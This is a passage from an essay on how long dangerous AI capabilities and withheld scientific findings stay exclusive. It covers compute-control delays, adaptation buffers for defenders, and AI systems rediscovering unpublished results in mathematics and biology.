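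Toner therefore proposes using the delay as an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people know a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. In that time, hospitals and power companies could improve their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Developers can extend the buffer by holding back open releases and by forecasting better. If a company sees a capability coming three months before its own model has it, and open-weight models take another six months to catch up, defenders have nine months to prepare instead of six. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues for adaptation as a complement to controls on the models themselves.

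Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained part of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They describe two effects of developers learning to do more with the same computing power. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and the richest developers can reach a higher level than before (the "performance effect"). Capabilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead. A leader is likely to discover a dangerous capability first, and can warn others and help them prepare before it spreads.

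Limits on computing power could in principle hold longer than secrecy, because a rival can't rediscover a warehouse full of chips. Suppose that outsiders have only a fraction 1/C of the computing power that the leader used, and that the amount needed for the same result falls by a factor of g each year. They catch up after

t = ln C / ln g

years. If g is 3, a limit that leaves outsiders with a tenth of the leader's computing power delays them by about 2.1 years, and a limit of a hundredth by 4.2 years. If outsiders also double their computing power every year, the delays fall to 1.3 and 2.6 years.

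A value of 3 for g fits Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, to train V3, which scored higher than GPT-4 when it came out 21 months later. The computing needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

In practice, the computing gap has delayed rivals less than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. With g at 3, the formula predicts a delay of more than two years. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, a statistically insignificant difference. The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, Moonshot AI may have benefited from published methods or other models' outputs, and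 OpenAI may have used more computing power than it needed. Still, this example gives little support to the idea that a tenfold disadvantage in chips holds a capable laboratory back for years.

Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of organisations that can build the largest clusters. Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks, which is consistent with the idea that rivals can fall behind at the frontier even while older capabilities spread quickly. A shortage of chips is only one possible reason for that weakness, however.

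Others think these delays are too short to be worth the trouble. Toner says many open-source advocates believe that trying to stop the spread of dangerous models would be draconian and would fail anyway. The 23 days between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 seem to support this view. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos argues against the open release of dangerous capabilities on the grounds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. But this also implies that a hospital would gain little from a delay of a few weeks.

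Defenders with more resources seem to have made good use of Mythos Preview's restriction. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks. Much of the increase may reflect the money that Anthropic and OpenAI put into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Still, once a company repairs a flaw, attackers can't exploit it months later with an open-weight model.

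A security fix has to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes shipped to users, for about $1,000 each. A few months is plenty of time to fix a browser that updates itself, but probably far too little to fix hospital equipment that its owner replaces every ten years.

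Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Something like this happened on a small scale in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Another group with an equally effective technique could have applied it to the copies of GLM-5.2 already in circulation, and defenders would have had no buffer.

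## Whether AI research is shortening the time to rediscovery

AI systems can now do some of the searching. Most of the measured rediscovery rates for scientific findings come from people who worked without them. Hagstrom surveyed scientists in 1966, and the protein structure records stop in 2017. Cheap AI systems could raise the rediscovery rate by adding searchers and by making each human searcher faster. But thousands of AI searchers may be copies of one model, so they would try the same ideas and fail on the same problems.

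If AI multiplied the effective number of searchers by five, Clancy's rate of 2.5 per cent a year would become 12.5 per cent, and the half-life of a secret would fall from 28 years to about 5.5. Nobody has measured the real multiplier, and the half-life depends heavily on it.

| Assumed multiplier | Rediscovery rate per year | Half-life | Still unfound after 20 years | Half-life with leaks at 0.05 a year |
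|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 28 years | 61% | 9 years |
| 2 | 0.05 | 14 years | 37% | 7 years |
| 5 | 0.125 | 5.5 years | 8% | 4 years |
| 20 | 0.5 | 17 months | under 0.01% | 15 months |

Mathematicians have taken up AI tools quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of that rise may be due to mathematicians being more open about using AI. The figures also don't measure how much AI speeds up research, because a mathematician who uses it may work only slightly faster than before.

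### Whether copies of a model count as separate searchers

More runs of a model may produce the same idea repeatedly, without the variety that more mathematicians would bring from their different educations. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. The model also often repeated itself when asked for a long list. A model might therefore reach a finding that human rivals would have missed, but running a thousand more copies of it might add little.

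*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broader claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the responses in several ways and did not find the two groups. They also objected that the original paper compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard by which any two answers to the same question will look alike. They left open whether the hivemind is real. Some similarity remained after they allowed for the weak comparison, and changing the prompts reliably made the answers more varied.

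A test on unsolved mathematics is more useful here than one on metaphors, which are far from research. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. The Lean requirement may hide some successes, because a proof can be much longer in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

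Epoch AI then ran Astra again on the same problems, usually with a larger budget. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts. Ten of those successes were on the two problems it had already solved, which it solved again on every attempt. It solved three other problems on some attempts but not all, and failed all 172 attempts on the remaining 63.

If Astra had an independent 3 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, ten attempts at each would solve about a quarter of the list. If it always solved the same two problems and never solved the rest, ten attempts would still solve only two. The results are closer to the second case. Human mathematicians also find some problems much easier than others, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the copies being alike and how much from the problems themselves. Either way, for someone hiding a result, the number of copies running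 matters little compared with whether the model can find the result at all.

A better model can change that quickly. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, and Astra had solved only five of those in the September attempts. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release in October. If someone had secretly held solutions to all 68 at the end of August, outsiders would have matched a quarter of them within about two months.

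That would be a half-life of about five months at a constant rate, but one new model produced much of the burst, so the rate probably wasn't constant. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve most of these problems. A secret that has lasted a long time is usually safer than a new one, but AI models remove some of that protection, because a problem that is hard for people may not be hard for a model.

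### Unpublished results that AI systems reached

A fair test of rediscovery would give an AI system a question that someone has already answered without releasing the answer. The First Proof project does this for mathematics. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, which they had solved with short proofs that had never appeared in print or online (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*), so the models could not have read the answers.

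In the first round, in February 2026, anyone with an AI system had about a week to try the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported unimpressive results overall. OpenAI thought an internal model had probably solved at least five of the problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before their authors solved them. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the proofs to thirty expert referees, who did not know which system had written each proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

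These are probably the clearest rediscoveries by AI systems so far, although a proof could pass without using the author's method. But the organisers gave each system a precise question that they knew had a short answer. A rival looking for a secret usually has to think of the question first, as did the outsiders who rediscovered GCHQ's idea of public-key cryptography.

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London had asked it how certain pieces of virus-like DNA come to be present in many species of bacteria. His group had worked out the answer over several years but had not yet published it. The system's leading suggestion, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses, matched the group's answer. Critics objected that earlier papers contained clues. The system had not copied the result, but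 it may have inferred it from those clues, and Penadés had also given it the question.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, in which a repeating pattern of DNA sits beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the group had not published its work, but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared key findings with it.

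Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts and says its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company used his work. If Anthropic is right, somewhat more than a year passed before anyone else found the pattern, which is a short time, but if Mestre is right, this was a leak and isn't evidence about the rediscovery rate. Outsiders can't tell which is right without access to the training data.

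Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the biologists asked only for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme, and the agents did not need a more specific goal. A team of 950 agents searched for 21 hours, selected 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, work that Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

Speeding up that search doesn't speed up the whole discovery by the same factor, though. If a four-year project includes a two-month database search, doing the search in a day shortens the project by only 4 per cent. Biologists still don't know what the viral system does.

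### Searching on a rumour

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows what AI agents can do with a vague clue. Whether these equations can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven, and on 1 September set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. OpenAI says its agents reached a solution to Navier–Stokes on 5 September, after about 88 hours.

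The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had been working on the problem. OpenAI did not need to know exactly what they had done, because it was trying several problems at once, and less than half of the text its agents wrote went into Navier–Stokes. Before AI, a rumour this vague would have been little use to a rival, since few departments could put a team on every famous problem at once. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, which a government could afford but a university would find expensive.

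The mathematician Terence Tao warned, in a comment reposted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), that even a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the original project has run its course. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions. That would leave outsiders with fewer clues and tools, partly offsetting the search power they gain from AI.

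Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says that nobody involved saw their work before they released it. But in a passage Willison quotes, it also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. This case is therefore not clear evidence of independent rediscovery either. Even if no data leaked, the rumour helped to start the search, so the four days can't be used to estimate how long a well-kept proof would go without being rediscovered.

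Both disputes raise a problem for secret holders that did not exist in 1970. A researcher who uses another company's AI system to work on a withheld finding gives that company a copy of some of the work, and has to trust the company not to look at it or train on it. AI use can therefore raise the rates of both leaks and rediscovery, and an outside observer may be unable to tell whether a particular secret was leaked or rediscovered.

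### The 722 manuscripts

We can learn little about the rate from successful cases unless we know how often AI systems fail. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and Ogburn and Thomas's list has the same weakness. OpenAI supplied a rough denominator on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

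If each family answers one problem, OpenAI thought the model's work was worth publishing for about 9 per cent of the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Counting only those results lowers the share to roughly 4 per cent.

Mathematicians soon found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. A Lean proof isn't a complete guarantee either. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not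 add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, secret findings that nobody knows to look for would be less safe from rediscovery than GCHQ's were.

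A rediscovery doesn't threaten a secret until someone notices it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. A correct proof that nobody reads could go unused for years, as Mendel's laws did. AI may shorten that delay too, by finding overlooked work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had actually found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

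### Research without a checkable answer

Mathematics may be the field where AI raises the rate of rediscovery most, because a computer can reject a bad proof at once and let the search continue. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on machine learning research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

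Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, and a model released a few months later might do better. Still, the contrast with First Proof is large. In both tests, people held an unpublished answer and the agents received the question, but the agents in the machine-learning test also had to decide which experiments would answer it.

Faster engineering shortens the delay that secrecy causes only where the search is mostly engineering. This may be the case when a laboratory has to test hundreds of training methods to find one that works.

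OpenAI is now withholding a finding of its own. On 26 October it said that its model had solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that physicists use to describe the universe, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof. Rivals know what OpenAI believes its model has proved, which is far more than OpenAI learned from the rumour about Navier–Stokes. If the proof is correct and another laboratory's AI system finds one before the committee releases it, historians will be able to measure how long the secret lasted.
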